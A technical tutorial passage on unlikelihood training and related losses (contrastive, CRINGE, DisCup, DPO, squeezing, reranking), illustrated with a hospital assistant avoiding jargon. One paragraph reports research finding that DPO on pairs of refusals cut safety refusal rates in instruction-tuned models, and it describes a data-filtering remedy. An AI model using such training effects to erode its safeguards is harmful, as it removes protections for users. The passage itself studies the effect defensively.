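The absolute values of the four logit changes in the table add up to 1.00, twice the probability of *hematoma*. Zhang (2026), in *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing*, proves that this total is always twice the rejected word's probability. A rejected word with a probability of 0.02 would therefore cause changes of only 0.04 in total, so the penalty weakens as the word becomes less likely. The penalty is strongest for words that the model is almost certain to write, which is dangerous if one of those words is harmless.

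### Human text and the model's own text

The token-level version of the method uses ordinary training text and needs no labels. At each step, the negative candidates are all the tokens that have already appeared in the text, except the actual next token. After "The scan shows a", the candidates are *The*, *scan*, *shows* and *a*. This discourages both repetition and common words, which are the most likely to have appeared already.

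But the prefixes in this version all come from people, who rarely repeat a sentence three times in a row. When a model generates text, it conditions on its own words. Once it starts repeating itself, its prefix is unlike anything in the training data, so a penalty applied to human prefixes doesn't teach it to stop.

The sequence-level version trains on those prefixes. The model reads the start of a human text and writes a continuation. A program then finds every n-gram (sequence of n tokens) that repeats an earlier one, and the loss penalises each token in the repeat. Suppose the hospital's model writes "The scan shows a bruise on your arm. The scan shows a bruise on your leg." With sequences of four words, the first seven words of the second sentence are negative candidates and *leg* is not. A patient with two bruises might need both sentences, but the rule penalises the repetition anyway.

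The continuation has no correct next token, so these updates contain only the penalty. Welleck and colleagues mix them equally with ordinary updates on human text, which keep the model fluent. Generating continuations is slow, so they save this stage for the end, running it for 1,500 updates after a main training run of up to 150,000.

### The repetition experiment

In their main experiment, Welleck and colleagues trained a 16-layer transformer on 100 million words of Wikipedia. With likelihood training alone and greedy decoding, it produced the 43% rate of repeated sequences mentioned earlier. Even with human-written prefixes, the model's top prediction was one of the previous 128 words 62% of the time, compared with 49% for the true next word.

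To test the remedy, they gave each model 50 words of an article and had it write the next 100. The repetition score is the share of four-word sequences in the continuation that duplicate another one. These are the results on the validation set:

| Training | Repetition, beam search | Repetition, greedy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 0.495 | 0.429 | 24.59 |
| Token-level unlikelihood | 0.327 | 0.274 | 25.62 |
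| Sequence-level unlikelihood | 0.018 | 0.130 | 24.28 |
| Both | 0.013 | 0.051 | 25.37 |
| Human text | 0.005 | 0.005 | – |

The short sequence-level stage reduced repetition far more than the token-level penalty did, which supports the argument for training on the model's own text. Beam search produced more repetition than greedy search with the original model, but less after sequence-level training. Perplexity hardly changed, because it measures predictions on human text, where loops don't arise.

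A further test suggests that the choice of candidates matters less than one might expect. When the sequence-level loss penalised a random tenth of the tokens in each continuation instead of the repeats, repetition still fell to 0.274 with beam search and 0.253 with greedy search, probably because so much of the model's text was repetition that random tokens were often repeats. Penalising a random 90% was too much, leaving greedy repetition at 0.434 and halving the number of different words in the continuations.

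Sequence-level fine-tuning also worked on GPT-2 Medium, a model that others had already trained. It cut greedy repetition from 0.506 to 0.042 and improved perplexity on the Wikipedia text from 20.75 to 18.49. However, ordinary fine-tuning on the same text brought perplexity down to 15.82, so the penalty did make the model worse at predicting text, which is not visible when comparing it only with the untuned model.

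Sampling is a simpler way to reduce repetition. With top-p sampling at a threshold of 0.9, the likelihood-trained model had a repetition score of only 0.015 on the test set, compared with 0.006 for human text. The model with both penalties scored 0.0007, so it repeated itself less than people do. These scores don't show whether readers prefer text from the retrained model to samples from the original.

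Welleck and colleagues showed crowdworkers an opening and two continuations and asked which was more natural. The model with both penalties, using beam search, beat the original model with beam search in 82% of comparisons. It won 59% of comparisons against the original with top-p sampling and 60% against beam search that blocks repeated four-word sequences, but neither result was statistically significant. Language researchers who didn't know which model was which had a stronger preference for it, choosing it over sampling by 30 to 6 and over blocking by 25 to 9. Crowdworkers still chose human text over it 64% of the time. Unlikelihood training clearly improved beam search, but the evidence that it beat sampling depends on a few dozen expert judgements.

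### Copied and overused words

Li and colleagues applied the method to dialogue, using a model they had pretrained on 2.2 billion examples from Reddit. They applied the penalty to the model's own replies and changed the rule for choosing which words to penalize.

To reduce copying, unlikelihood training can penalise any token in an n-gram that already occurs in the conversation or its background material. Some copying is normal. In Wizard of Wikipedia, a dataset of conversations in which one speaker consults encyclopedia articles, 16% of the n-grams in human replies came from the context, compared with 44% for the likelihood-trained model. The penalty lowered the model's copying to 23% but raised repetition within replies from 1.4% to 3.7%. Penalising both reduced copying to 31% and repetition to 0.9%.

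The largest gain was on ELI5, a set of questions that call for long, simple answers. The original model repeated 62% of n-grams within its answers, compared with 1% for people. A penalty on these repeats cut the rate to 5.5%, raised generation F1 from 0.130 to 0.183 and barely changed perplexity. Human judges also preferred the new answers.

For overused words, every token in the reply is a negative candidate, with a weight that compares the model's recent word frequencies with those of people:

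weight of c = P_model(c) × log(P_model(c) / P_human(c))

The penalty applies only to words that the model uses more often than people do. If *hematoma* makes up 0.4% of the words in the assistant's reports and 0.1% of those in doctors' letters to patients, its weight is 0.004 × log 4 = 0.0055. If *the* makes up 5.5% of the words in the reports and 5% of those in the letters, its weight is 0.055 × log 1.1 = 0.0052. A common word that the model slightly overuses therefore gets about the same weight as a rare word that it uses four times too often. The weights are tiny, which may be why Li and colleagues tried values of α up to 1,000.

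The word classes are based on how often people use each word in ConvAI2 conversations. The most frequent words make up 40% of human usage, the medium class 30% and the rarest 10%.

| α | Frequent | Medium | Rarest | Perplexity | Generation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 49.1% | 28.2% | 6.8% | 11.4 | 0.199 |
| 10 | 45.9% | 32.8% | 5.8% | 11.9 | 0.201 |
| 100 | 43.0% | 33.5% | 7.1% | 12.5 | 0.190 |
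| 1,000 | 39.9% | 33.9% | 7.3% | 14.4 | 0.174 |
| Human text | 40.0% | 30.0% | 10.0% | – | – |

At the highest setting, the share of frequent words matched human usage. But medium-frequency words made up much of the difference and rose above the human level, while the share of the rarest words barely increased. People who compared whole conversations and chose which partner they would rather talk to at length significantly preferred the models with α at 10 and 100 to the original, but not the model with α at 1,000. Matching human word counts therefore seems a poor target once it makes the text less fluent.

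Recent models still overuse words, though different ones. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) detects this with the plain ratio of a word's frequency in model text to its frequency in human text. By this measure, *hematoma* would score 4 and *the* 1.1. In stories by Gemma-3-12B, a Google model, the name "Elara" appeared about 85,000 times as often as in human text. Like sequence-level unlikelihood, the paper's method trains on the exact points where the model began an overused phrase, but it uses a different loss that also specifies acceptable replacements. This removed 83% to 92% of the listed patterns and kept a rating of writing quality within 1% of the original.

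### Lists of terms and formal rules

A developer can also list the rejected terms in advance and weight each one by severity. *Paragraph-level Simplification of Medical Texts* (Devaraj, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) bases the weights on how strongly each term marks a text as technical, while *Medical Text Simplification* (Flores, Huang and colleagues, 2023) uses each word's estimated school reading grade. Both methods penalise a term only when it is the model's top choice. If the hospital gave *hematoma* a weight of 3 and *fracture* a weight of 1, the penalty for the step in the worked example would be 3 × 0.69 ≈ 2.08, and *fracture* would add nothing to it.

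For formal languages, a program can work out the candidates exactly. Zhang trained Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small recent model, to translate sentences into a notation for their logical meaning. At each step, a checker rejects any of the model's 32 most probable tokens that would break the notation's rules. The penalty is −log(1 − m), where m is the total probability of the rejected tokens. In the hospital example, rejecting both *hematoma* and *fracture* would give a loss of 1.05 with this formula, compared with 0.86 when each word has its own logarithm.

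After a tenth of the training, the penalty had raised accuracy by 3.6 to 11.0 percentage points, depending on the amount of data. Most of this advantage had disappeared by the end of training. With 600 training examples, the final gain averaged 0.74 points over five runs, which ranged from 4.15 points worse to 5.01 points better. The likelihood loss was already lowering the probability of rejected tokens. Without any penalty, their share of the probability fell from about 14% to below 2% in the first sixth of training. The strength of the penalty's effect is proportional to that share, so adding it made little difference after that.

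This helps explain why unlikelihood training had a much larger effect on repetition. Every training example in Zhang's experiment obeyed the rules, so imitation was enough to teach the model those rules, whereas Welleck and colleagues' model still repeated itself after being trained to imitate human text.

### Contradictory replies

Contradiction is harder to penalise because no word is contradictory by itself. Li and colleagues used a dataset of sentence pairs from conversations, labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, is neutral or contradicts it. They trained the model with the likelihood loss on the first two kinds of pair. They applied the unlikelihood loss to every token of the second sentence in about 110,000 contradictory pairs.

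The test compared the model's perplexity on a coherent reply and a contradictory one, and counted the reply with the lower perplexity as selected. The original model selected a neutral reply over a contradictory one only 18% of the time, far below chance. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because contradictions tend to reuse the words of the sentence they contradict. Unlikelihood training raised the rate to 78%. For replies that follow from the first sentence, the rate rose from 72% to 96%, and from 41% to 85% in a harder set where the connection was less natural. The average perplexity of contradictory replies rose from 12.5 to 248.9, while perplexity on ordinary ConvAI2 conversations rose only from 11.4 to 11.9.

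One pair of examples indicates that the model learned more than a list of bad words. When a speaker had said they didn't like running, training raised the perplexity of "I love running" from 25.5 to 226.9 and lowered that of "I despise running" from 29.9 to 9.4. When the speaker had said they did like running, the perplexity of "I love running" fell to 3.1 and that of "I despise running" rose to 247.1.

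The gains were smaller in full conversations, where the model must compare a reply with everything said so far. It ranked neutral replies above contradictory ones 70% of the time, up from 37%, and the perplexity of contradictory replies rose only from 35.9 to 63.5. The original model hadn't trained on the coherent pairs from the new dataset, so some of the improvement may come from training on those pairs rather than from the penalty. The researchers supplied all the replies, so the results don't show how often the model contradicts itself when it writes its own.

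### Which words in a bad text to penalise

Labelling every token of a bad text as a negative candidate also punishes its harmless words. Suppose the hospital trains on equal numbers of correct and incorrect reports, and all of them begin with *The*. For that token, the average loss is

−½ log p − ½ α log(1 − p)

This loss is lowest at p = 1/(1 + α). With α at 1, the model would learn to start with *The* only half the time, although every report should start with it. With α at 0.01, the probability would be 0.99, but the penalty on words that are actually wrong would be just as weak.

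Long answers make this worse, since a failed solution to a maths problem may contain hundreds of correct steps. In *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) took 50,000 wrong solutions that their models found highly probable and penalised every token in them, keeping α at 0.0001 to avoid unstable training. The penalty added little to their method, which also trains on unfamiliar correct solutions. Across six benchmarks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 25.6% of problems with the penalty and 26.2% without it, while a 7-billion-parameter model solved 37.0% with it and 38.8% without. After further training by reinforcement learning, the smaller model did slightly better with the penalty, at 29.0% against 28.4%, and the larger one scored the same either way.

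Later methods try to find the tokens that made an answer fail. *Pivot-SD* (2026), which trains diffusion language models, applies the unlikelihood loss only to a few selected tokens in each failed answer, because the rest often contains valid syntax or correct algebra.

Pei, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Negative Self-Distillation*, select tokens by comparing two prompts. One is the normal question, and the other also tells the model to reason badly, for instance as a "careless reasoner". Each token that the model writes then gets the weight

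max(0, P(token | bad prompt) − P(token | normal prompt))

The hospital could use an instruction to write for surgeons as its bad prompt. If that instruction raised the probability of *hematoma* from 0.50 to 0.70, the word would get a weight of 0.20, while a comma with a probability of 0.99 under both prompts would get a weight of zero. Pei and colleagues also cap the loss, because the uncapped version penalizes near-certain tokens such as punctuation most heavily. They add a term that keeps the model close to its original probabilities. Training became unstable without that term.

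On seven maths benchmarks, the method raised the average scores of Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters by 2.3, 7.5 and 6.0 percentage points respectively. These gains are much larger than those Mu and colleagues got from their penalty, but the set-ups differ in too many ways to attribute the difference to the choice of tokens alone. It is unclear what the weights pick out. The method still performed competitively when Pei and colleagues replaced the bad instructions with irrelevant Wikipedia articles, so it may not depend on finding errors in reasoning.

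Lagutin, Gavrilov and Kalaidin (2021), in *Implicit Unlikelihood Training*, avoid the problem of selecting negative candidates by scoring the whole text. They point out that negative candidates can be difficult to construct for a label such as toxicity, where an external classifier gives one score to a complete text. Their method adds reinforcement learning to the sequence-level loss. The model writes a batch of continuations, each gets a reward, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. With a reward of 1 minus the repetition score, repetition under greedy decoding in GPT-2 Small fell to between 0.005 and 0.009, compared with 0.056 for unlikelihood training alone, at about the same perplexity. But they tested the method only on repetition, where a program can easily find the negative candidates, and left toxicity to future work.

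## Where the probability goes when a word is penalised

Probabilities add up to 1, so other words gain whatever *hematoma* loses. The unlikelihood loss names the word to avoid but not the word to write instead. In the worked step, *hematoma* fell from 0.50 to 0.32, and *fracture*, which is also fairly technical and names a different injury, rose from 0.15 to 0.19. More steps of the same size, acting directly on the logits, have this effect:

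| Next word | Start | After 1 step | After 3 steps | After 10 steps | *Hematoma* banned outright |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hematoma | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0 |
| bruise | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| fracture | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| break | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

The penalty raises each remaining word's logit in proportion to that word's probability, so the ratio between likelier and less likely words grows at every step. Banning the word and rescaling the rest would keep those ratios the same. Under the penalty, *bruise* goes from six times as likely as *break* to 17 times as likely. *Break*, the plainest of the four words, ends with a lower probability than it started with, even though it was not penalised.

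The hospital gets a good result here only because the second most likely word happened to be *bruise*. If it had been *contusion*, a doctor's term for a bruise, the same ten steps would have raised the probability of *contusion* to 0.73. A penalty on a fixed list of words therefore works only if the list includes the likely synonyms.

*Hematoma* also becomes harder to remove as it gets rarer. After ten steps, the push is about an eighth as strong as it was at first, and lowering the word's probability to 0.01 would take about 50 more steps. Because the model uses the same weights for all prefixes, the penalty could also make *hematoma* less likely in a letter to a surgeon, where it is the right word.

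Ordinary training limits the leak when the training text supplies a correct next word. Welleck and colleagues work out the gradient of the full loss, in which the logit of any word j that is neither correct nor rejected changes by

−P(j | prefix) × (1 − α × p / (1 − p))

Here p is the rejected word's probability. With α at 1, the logits of words that are neither correct nor rejected fall when p is below 0.5 and rise when it is above. In the hospital example p is 0.5, so the logits of *fracture* and *break* don't change. But a toxic reply or a contradictory sentence has no correct alternative paired with it, so only the penalty applies.

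### Penalising several words at once

Adding *fracture* to the list of rejected words doesn't necessarily fix the problem. The penalty on *fracture* lowers its logit by 0.15, but the penalty on *hematoma* raises it by 0.15, so it doesn't change. The logit of *hematoma* still falls, so the probability of *fracture* rises slightly, from 0.150 to 0.156. If the probability of *hematoma* had started above 0.50, the logit of *fracture* would have risen too.

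In *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) point out that unlikelihood training promotes irrelevant words and, when there are several negative candidates, may also promote some of those candidates. Zhang's penalty for formal languages avoids promoting rejected words because its single logarithm lowers each rejected word's logit by that word's own probability, regardless of which other words are rejected.

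Jiang and colleagues' solution is to compare each rejected word with the correct one. If z stands for a logit, their loss is

log(1 + Σ exp(z of rejected word − z of correct word)), summed over the rejected words

This loss changes only the logits of the correct and rejected words. With *bruise* as the correct word and *hematoma* as the only rejected one, a step of size 1 raises the logit of *bruise* by 0.625 and lowers that of *hematoma* by the same amount. The probability of *bruise* becomes 0.55 and that of *hematoma* 0.26, while *fracture* and *break* stay at about 0.15 and 0.05.

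The contrastive loss was tested on repetition by fine-tuning GPT-2 Small on Wikipedia text, with the previous 60 tokens treated as rejected words. With greedy decoding, 50.9% of four-word sequences were repeats after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.9% after token-level unlikelihood training, 14.4% after adding the sequence-level stage, and 0.8% with the contrastive loss. The rate in human text was 1.1%. The comparison somewhat favours the contrastive loss, because the two-stage unlikelihood model broke down at the standard learning rate and had to be trained at a tenth of it. The contrastive loss raised perplexity only from 18.0 to 18.7 on 512-token passages, the usual measure, but from 26.0 to 64.0 on 50-token passages.

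### The CRINGE loss

Jiang and colleagues' loss needs a correct word for every rejected one, which a toxic reply can't supply. Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The Cringe Loss*, let the model suggest one. For each token of a bad text, the program takes the model's k most probable tokens, leaves out the rejected token, and samples one of the others in proportion to its probability. The loss then compares the two:

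CRINGE loss = log(1 + exp(z of rejected token − z of sampled token))

Good texts get the ordinary likelihood loss, and a weight α sets how much the CRINGE loss counts.

This directs the probability to a specific word, but that word comes from the model's own predictions. After rejecting *hematoma*, the program would sample *bruise* 60% of the time, *fracture* 30% and *break* 10%. When it samples *fracture*, a single step of size 1 raises that word's probability from 0.15 to 0.36, a much larger increase than the unlikelihood loss caused. Adolphs and colleagues describe the model as an approximate oracle for good alternatives. That is reasonable when most of the model's likely words are acceptable, as when an otherwise polite model occasionally writes an insult, but less so for a hospital assistant that writes jargon by default.

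The method's second part can catch such mistakes. After training, the model writes new replies to the original prompts, and a classifier trained on the original examples labels them good or bad. These replies join the training data, and training starts again. If the first round taught the assistant to write *fracture*, the classifier can label those reports bad, and *fracture* becomes a rejected word in the next round. In Adolphs and colleagues' tests, two rounds were enough for large gains, and the iterative version did best overall.

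### DisCup

*DisCup* (Zhang and Song, 2022) uses a discriminator, a classifier like FUDGE's, to pick both the wanted and the unwanted tokens during training. It trains only a control prompt, about ten vectors placed before the input like extra tokens, and leaves the generator's weights unchanged.

At every position in the training text, the frozen generator proposes its k most probable next tokens. The discriminator reads the prefix with each candidate c added and returns a score d(c), the probability of the label. Two softmax functions turn these scores into weights:

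wanted weight s(c) = softmax of d(c) / T

unwanted weight s′(c) = softmax of (1 − d(c)) / T

The temperature T controls how sharply the weights favor the best and worst candidates. The loss is

−Σ s(c) × log P(c | prompt, prefix) − Σ s′(c) × log(1 − P(c | prompt, prefix))

The first sum is a likelihood loss with several correct answers, and the second is a weighted unlikelihood loss. With T at 0.2, the hospital's words would get these weights:

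| Next word | Discriminator's score | Wanted weight | Unwanted weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| hematoma | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| bruise | 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| fracture | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| break | 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.01 |

This stops probability from simply moving to a synonym. If *contusion* is likely enough to attract probability, it will be among the generator's top candidates, and the discriminator will score it. The drawback is that the generator's own probabilities only determine which words become candidates. The likelihood part pulls *break* toward 0.59, although the generator gave it 0.05 and the patient may not have broken anything. Bayes' rule, which combines the generator's probabilities with the discriminator's scores, gave *break* only 0.11.

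To test how much the unlikelihood part contributes, Zhang and Song steered GPT-2 toward positive or negative text. They used a separate classifier to measure the share of continuations with the intended sentiment.

| Target and opening | Without unlikelihood | With unlikelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Positive text, neutral opening | 91.6% | 95.0% |
| Positive text, negative opening | 49.9% | 65.0% |
| Negative text, neutral opening | 90.6% | 93.6% |
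| Negative text, positive opening | 60.8% | 68.8% |

The penalty helped most when the opening's sentiment was opposite to the target, presumably because more of the generator's likely words were then unwanted. Perplexity rose from 44.2 to 48.7 for positive text and from 36.7 to 45.6 for negative text. FUDGE, which uses a discriminator at every decoding step, produced positive text after 56.0% of negative openings, with a perplexity of 228.8. Moving the discriminator into training therefore seems to have made the text far more fluent, and it also means that generation needs no classifier.

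### Preference training without a floor

The same problem appears in DPO, short for direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of replies to a prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, define its loss as

−log sigmoid( β × [ log(P(preferred) / P_ref(preferred)) − log(P(rejected) / P_ref(rejected)) ] )

P_ref is the probability from a fixed copy of the model made before this training, and β controls how strongly the loss keeps the model close to that copy. The loss depends only on how the preferred reply's probability changes relative to the rejected reply's. Suppose both start at 0.20. If the preferred reply falls to 0.10 and the rejected one to 0.01, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.58 with β at 0.1. The combined probability of all other replies grows from 0.60 to 0.89, and the loss doesn't depend on which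 of those replies gain probability.

DPO also penalises rejected words differently from unlikelihood training. It lowers log P(rejected), whereas unlikelihood training raises log(1 − P(rejected)). For a single token with probability p, the two gradients point in the same direction, but the unlikelihood gradient is p / (1 − p) times as large, so at p = 0.05 it is about 19 times weaker. The unlikelihood penalty therefore fades as a word becomes rare. This leaves a little *hematoma* behind, but it is also a safeguard against pushing rare words down further. The log P term has no such safeguard of its own and can fall without limit.

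Rafailov and colleagues tried a baseline that raised the log-probability of preferred replies and lowered that of rejected ones. They call it unlikelihood, although its penalty does not fade as the rejected text becomes less likely, as the penalty in Welleck and colleagues' loss does. When asked to summarise a Reddit post, the trained model wrote "girl" and then "when" over and over. They attribute this to lowering likelihoods without constraint. DPO limits the lowering by giving each pair of replies a weight that shrinks as the gap between them widens.

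### The squeezing effect

That weight doesn't always shrink enough. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, show that pushing down an already unlikely word can move probability to the most likely word, even from words that weren't penalised. Suppose the patient's bones are intact, so the hospital rejects *break*. Lowering its log-probability with a step of size 1 reduces *break* from 0.05 to 0.01 and raises *hematoma* from 0.50 to 0.58. *Hematoma* gains about twice what *break* loses, and the rest comes from *bruise*, which falls from 0.30 to 0.28, and *fracture*, which falls from 0.15 to 0.12.

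Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They prove that in a simple classifier with a softmax output, the rejected option always loses probability and the most probable of the other options always gains. The effect is stronger when the rejected option is less probable and when the model already concentrates its probability on a few options. Both conditions are common in DPO, which often trains confident models on replies that people or other models wrote.

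The preferred reply offsets the downward push on the rejected one only where both continue the same text. If the two replies were single words following the same prompt, the gradient would raise the preferred word's logit, lower the rejected word's and leave the others unchanged. Longer replies soon diverge, and after that the gradient only pushes down the words of the rejected reply, without raising a preferred word in the same context. This can also affect the preferred reply, because the model uses the same weights for both.

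Ren and Sutherland trained models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs and tracked the log-probabilities of many kinds of reply to 500 of the prompts. During DPO, the preferred replies lost probability, as did the rejected ones and every other kind of reply they tracked. The lost probability went to the tokens that were most likely under the model. The total log-probability of the most likely token at each position in the preferred reply rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. A model that keeps raising the probability of its most likely tokens can easily fall into repetition, which is the fault that unlikelihood training was invented to fix.

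The same experiment measured whether penalising a whole sentence moves probability to its paraphrases. Paraphrases of a rejected reply also lost probability, even though they never appeared in training, but more slowly than the reply itself.

As a remedy, Ren and Sutherland propose fine-tuning the model on the rejected replies as well as the preferred ones before DPO, so that the rejected replies are no longer unlikely when DPO lowers their probability. ChatGPT and Claude compared the resulting model's answers with those of a model trained without this step. Before DPO, the new model won 47% of comparisons with either judge. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% according to ChatGPT and 60% according to Claude.

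Later work found the effect in other settings. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) attributes DPO's instability in vision-language models to "easy negatives", which are rejected replies to which the model already assigns low probability. DPO often gives these pairs too much weight, so the rejected reply keeps contributing a large, noisy gradient. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) notes that such negative gradients also occur in machine unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a model, and in reinforcement learning methods such as GRPO. Many of these methods reverse the sign of an ordinary training step, so they lose the convergence guarantees of ordinary training.

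### Replies that are too similar

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) give a different explanation for why preferred replies become less likely, an effect they call likelihood displacement. It can happen even with one prompt and one-word answers, where updating the logits directly would be harmless. A model can't move its logits independently, because it computes each one as the dot product of a vector for the word and a vector for the current state, and words with related meanings have related vectors.

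The mechanism can be shown with an invented example in which each word has a two-coordinate vector and the first coordinate measures how negative the word is. *Never* is (2, 1), *No* is (1, 1) and *Yes* is (−1, 1). Training the model to prefer *No* to *Never* moves the state in the direction of *No* minus *Never*, which is (−1, 0). A move of that size lowers the logit of *Never* by 2 and that of *No* by 1, and raises that of *Yes* by 1. *No* gains on *Never*, as intended, but *Yes* gains on both. When Razin and colleagues trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, on this preference, the probability of *No* fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and *Yes* was among the words that gained most.

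Training a model to prefer one refusal over another can undo its safety training. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two replies to each of a set of unsafe requests, then used DPO to teach it to prefer refusals. The model usually refused already, so for more than 70% of the requests both replies were refusals, and a reward model chose between them. After training, the refusal rate on those requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and for Gemma-2B-IT it fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Results on new requests were similar. Much of the training had made one of two refusals less likely, and the probability it lost went to replies that complied with the request.

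The squeezing effect alone doesn't account for this well. Both replies came from the model being trained, so the rejected ones should not have been especially rare. Replies written by a range of other models caused no displacement, although the trained model probably considered them less likely. Similarity therefore seems to matter in its own right. To measure it, Razin and colleagues add up the model's state vectors over each reply and calculate

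score = (preferred sum · rejected sum) − (preferred sum · preferred sum)

The dot means the dot product, which measures how far two vectors point the same way. Higher scores indicate more similar replies. Sets of training pairs with higher scores had larger falls in the probability of the preferred replies. The number of edits separating the two replies did not predict these falls.

Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop in refusals and raised the refusal rate. Keeping much more than 15% brought the drop back. Adding an ordinary likelihood loss on the preferred replies also prevented the drop but raised refusals less. Razin and colleagues accept that displacement is often harmless in general training, where the probability may go to other good answers.

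*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) splits DPO's gradient into a part that raises the probability of preferred replies and a part that lowers the probability of rejected ones, then measures how far each moves the model toward its final answers. On prompts like those in training, the first part accounted for most of the movement and the second had no clear effect. On unfamiliar prompts, the second part affected the answers, but only later in training. Lowering the probability of rejected replies may therefore help a model generalise, even if it contributes little on prompts like those in training.

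### Unlikelihood during pretraining

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) applied the unlikelihood penalty from the start of training, instead of fine-tuning a model that had already learned to write bad text. They trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens to avoid toxic text, personal data or badly formatted Python code. An automatic scorer rated every sentence or line of code. Tokens in those that scored above a threshold got the likelihood loss, and tokens in the rest got the unlikelihood loss.

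The results of unlikelihood training depended heavily on the task. It greatly reduced toxicity, and its model was by far the hardest to provoke into toxic replies when another language model searched for provoking prompts over ten rounds. But it only slightly reduced personal data and formatting errors, and of all the methods that used the scores, its model was the easiest to provoke into producing personal data.

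The number of available substitutes may explain why a penalty works better against toxic text than against names and phone numbers. Toxic text relies on a fairly small set of words, so a penalty can make each of them less likely. Names and phone numbers are almost unlimited in variety, so when a penalty makes one less likely, the model can produce another instead.

Unlikelihood training succeeded in reducing toxicity, but the resulting model did very badly at predicting the last word of a passage, a test of general ability. The model trained against personal data did as well on this test as one trained in the ordinary way. Unlikelihood training also scored lowest of all the methods on writing working code. Since the loss penalised every token in a bad sentence, it must have lowered the probability of many ordinary words too.

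Conditional training avoided most of this damage. It puts a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence, trains on all of them with the ordinary likelihood loss, and uses the "good" marker as a prompt when generating text. The average toxicity score fell from 0.0141 with ordinary training to 0.0011, with little or no loss of general ability on the language tests. The model learns from bad sentences without having to make their words less likely in good ones.

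## Reranking the candidates that beam search returns

In reranking, beam search returns k complete texts, a classifier scores each one, and the program returns the text with the highest score. This leaves the generator's weights and logits unchanged. Because the classifier scores complete texts, it can check whether a report that says "The scan shows a hematoma" goes on to explain the word, whereas a future discriminator has to score that sentence by what usually follows. The classifier can also process the text in both directions, and it doesn't need to share the generator's vocabulary.

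Reranking also takes far fewer classifier runs. FUDGE scores 200 candidates per step, which takes 40,000 runs for a 200-token report, while reranking 50 candidates takes 50. But the generator has to produce 50 reports instead of one. It produces all 50 using its ordinary probabilities, so a strong preference for the label can't create the strings of loaded words that DExperts produced at high guidance strengths.

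### Scoring the finished texts

The program can rank the candidates by the classifier's score alone or mix that score with the generator's log-probability:

score(text) = log P(text) + λ × log P(label | text)

With λ at 1, this score is the logarithm of P(text) × P(label | text), so the highest-scoring candidate is the one most probable under the target distribution. Suppose one report uses *hematoma* and has a log-probability of −12 and a 0.1 chance of being plain, while another uses *bruise* and has −14 and 0.8. At λ = 1 they score −14.3 and −14.2, so the *bruise* report is narrowly preferred. At λ = 0.5 they score −13.2 and −14.1, so the *hematoma* report is preferred.

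Every extra token lowers log P(text), so the mixed score favors short texts. Li and Jurafsky (2016), in *Mutual Information and Diverse Decoding Improve Neural Machine Translation*, added a term for length, along with scores from two more models:

score = log P(translation | source) + λ × log P(source | translation) + γ × log P(translation) + η × length

The λ term comes from a model that translates in the opposite direction, and the γ term comes from an ordinary language model. The three weights were chosen to maximize BLEU, a word-overlap score for translations, on held-out sentences.

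*Sequence-to-Sequence Generation for Spoken Dialogue via Deep Syntax Trees and Strings* (Dušek and Jurčíček, 2016) describes an early system that used a classifier as the reranker. Its generator turned a list of facts about a restaurant into a sentence. The classifier predicted which facts each finished sentence expressed, and the program counted the mismatches with the input, multiplied the count by 100 and subtracted the result from the sentence's log-probability. One mismatch therefore lowered the score as much as dividing the sentence's probability by e¹⁰⁰, so the generator's probabilities mostly decided between sentences with the same number of mismatches. Dušek and Jurčíček counted the wrong, missing and repeated facts in 42 outputs by hand.

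| Decoding | Errors | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 37 | 52.54 |
| Beam search, 100 candidates | 32 | 55.84 |
| Reranking, 5 candidates | 27 | 61.18 |
| Reranking, 10 candidates | 21 | 62.40 |
| Reranking, 100 candidates | 19 | 62.76 |

When the input described a French restaurant by the river, greedy search and beam search both produced a sentence saying it served Italian food, but the reranker found a correct sentence further down the list. The gain was less clear for a second version of the system, which generated syntax trees first. With that version, greedy search made 20 errors and beam search made 28. Reranking 100 candidates reduced that to 19, so it did little more than offset the errors beam search had added.

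### A translation study

Lee, Auli and Ranzato (2021), in *Discriminative Reranking for Neural Machine Translation*, trained a much larger reranker. It reads the source sentence together with one candidate translation and returns a number. For each training sentence, they had the generator produce 50 candidates and rescaled the candidates' BLEU scores so that the best got 1 and the worst 0. A softmax with a temperature of 0.5 turns these values into target probabilities, which makes the best candidate's target e², or about 7.4, times the worst one's. A second softmax turns the reranker's own numbers into probabilities, and the loss is

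−Σ target probability × log(reranker's probability), summed over the candidates

At test time, the program mixes the reranker's score with the generator's log-probability. The table shows BLEU on the test sets. The "combined" column adds scores from a language model and a model that translates backward, much as in Li and Jurafsky's formula. The last column shows BLEU when the program always picks the candidate with the highest BLEU, which requires knowing the human translation.

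| Languages | Beam search | Reranked | Combined | Best on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 27.7 | 31.5 | 31.8 | 37.4 |
| English to German | 26.6 | 29.0 | 29.7 | 35.9 |
| Russian to English | 34.3 | 37.1 | 37.3 | 47.0 |
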